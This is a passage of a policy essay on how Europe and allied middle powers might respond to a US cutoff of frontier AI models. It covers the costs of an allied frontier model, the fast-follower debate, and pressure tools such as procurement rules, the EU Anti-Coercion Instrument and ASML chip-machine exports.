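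He would rather see governments negotiate long-term deals to import AI, with several competing suppliers to protect against price rises and data centres in different places to protect against shortages. In case of a complete cutoff, he recommends secure computers for the most sensitive work and a weaker model from an allied country, such as Mistral's, as a fallback.

The June export order made Leicht take the possibility of a cutoff more seriously. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates how much a group of allies would have to spend over four years to build their own frontier model.

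| Item | Cost in $ billion |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters and industry on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computers until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Energy and power grids | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

Leicht rounds this to $500 billion and calls the figures informed guesses. He expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, according to Reed's summary of a later interview. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, because he thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea are too close to Washington to be reliable members. He doesn't expect any of it to happen.

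He rejects the cheaper plan of a "fast-follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. If the US government withholds the best models, a follower cannot learn from them and its own model will not be good enough. If the government does not withhold them, a country can buy them instead.

Leicht's view that second place is not enough seems too strict for cyber defence. A hospital mainly faces criminals, who will mostly use open models and stolen accounts, so a model a few months behind the frontier could find many of the flaws that matter to the hospital. Leicht is probably right about a foreign ministry that American or Chinese intelligence agencies might attack. His own fallback for a cutoff is also a fast-follower, so he objects to one more as a national strategy than as a precaution.

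Leicht told 80,000 Hours that Washington would resist an allied follower publishing its weights, because any dangerous American capability would then be available to every terrorist within about four months. European regulators should worry too, because if EUROPA's model became good at hacking, other countries would complain to the EU as its home government.

*Against Comparative Advantage* argues for national models by citing South Korea, which built one of the world's most efficient steelmakers after the World Bank advised against it in the 1960s. The precedent is encouraging, but steelmaking changes slowly, and a new mill can sell steel for decades. The Korea Times (2026) published the opposite view, that AI moves too fast for national champions to pay off. On cost, the Commission replies that not building frontier AI may cost Europe even more. That could be true, but it does not show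 that Europe would succeed if it spent the money.

Smaller countries might cooperate on the parts that are easier to share. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests that they pool resources for work that needs scale and open their public contracts to one another's companies, particularly in areas such as health care and transport. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* lists shared sovereignty as one of four strategies, along with specialising, aligning with a superpower and using AI from several countries. A shared team that tests open models would be a modest start. It would cost far less than Leicht's project, and its results would still be useful if one member left.

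### Putting pressure on Washington

A government that cannot replace American models can try to make refusal costly.

| Measure | What has to happen first | Who else would be hurt | Likely American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement limits | A new EU law, or a security reason for excluding a supplier | Public bodies that lose the best tools | Limits on European service companies |
| Anti-Coercion Instrument | Economic pressure meant to change an EU or national decision | European importers and customers | More tariffs |
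| Limits on chipmaking machines | New export restrictions on security grounds, or as an anti-coercion measure | The Dutch maker ASML, Taiwan and Korea | Blocking American parts and technology |

**Procurement.** In June the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would steer sensitive public work away from suppliers with ties to countries outside the EU. A world trade agreement obliges the EU to open many public contracts to American companies, with an exception for essential security. *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, a paper from the American research centre ICLE, accepts the aim of reducing dependence but argues that Europe cannot get the AI services it most needs without foreign chips, models and finance. Strict limits could therefore deprive European cyber agencies of the models they have been asking for.

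The United States has already threatened retaliation over European digital rules. In December 2025 its trade office named European companies that could face fees or restrictions, including SAP, Siemens and Mistral. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed those rules, from entering the country. Because Mistral is among the companies named, excluding its American rivals to protect it could expose it to US retaliation.

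The EU's **Anti-Coercion Instrument**, in force since December 2023, applies when a foreign country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The EU can then respond with tariffs, limits on services, exclusion from public contracts and other restrictions.

A refusal to supply a model is not enough to justify using the instrument. The June export order cut Europeans off, but Washington demanded nothing in return, and Leicht thinks it barely considered its allies. The instrument would fit much better if the US government withheld models until the Commission dropped its cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. President Trump's threat of "a very big price" after the Google fine comes closer to coercion than the export order did.

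The procedure is also slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and EU governments then have eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority whether there is coercion. After that the EU must try to negotiate. Any countermeasure would take about six months, whereas the June order lasted 18 days. Threatening to use the instrument may work faster. In January 2026 several European politicians called for using it after Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland. He withdrew the tariff threat within days, although falling markets and talks with NATO may have mattered more.

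Smaller countries have less protection. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due.

**Chipmaking machines.** ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. European rules currently let most sensitive goods go to the United States under a general licence, so restricting exports of these machines there would require a change to those rules or a decision under the Anti-Coercion Instrument.

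Withholding ASML's machines would be an imprecise way to put pressure on an American AI developer, because companies in Taiwan and South Korea use most of them. Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips that Nvidia designs for American developers, so to put pressure on Anthropic, the Netherlands would have to stop ASML from supplying TSMC, which had no part in the dispute. TSMC's existing machines would keep working for a while, so the chip shortage would develop slowly. ASML also makes the light source for these machines in San Diego, and the US government could block its export.

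Leicht would save this pressure for one modest demand, that Washington keep selling chips to the allied project. Nvidia would then have a reason to argue the allies' case in Washington. In *The Future’s Not Set*, guywj would instead use the pressure to get access to American models. guywj argues that either coalition might fall apart, but one seeking access would not have to pay for a frontier model first. That is a good argument if access is what the coalition needs, but this approach gives no protection against a later American government that would rather lose the chips than share the model.

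China has shown that a country can win concessions by restricting supplies. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, chips and weapons. Within three weeks the United States agreed to suspend for a year a rule that had extended its export restrictions to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries, and China suspended its new controls for the same period. But China does not rely on American troops for its defence, as much of Europe does, and it was already in a trade war with the United States.

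Using such pressure also encourages its target to become less dependent. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) notes that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the harder Washington will try to build a domestic replacement. Likewise, every cutoff of American AI gives allies another reason to build or buy elsewhere. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that countries should be willing to turn to China if the United States refuses them access and China does not. Chicago Policy Review expects turning to China to leave Europe more dependent than before.

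Europe would do best to prepare these measures and say in advance what would trigger them. A credible list might discourage Washington from demanding that Europe drop a law in exchange for access to a model. It would do little to prevent another sudden security order like the one in June, because the officials issuing it would not be considering Europe or how it might retaliate.
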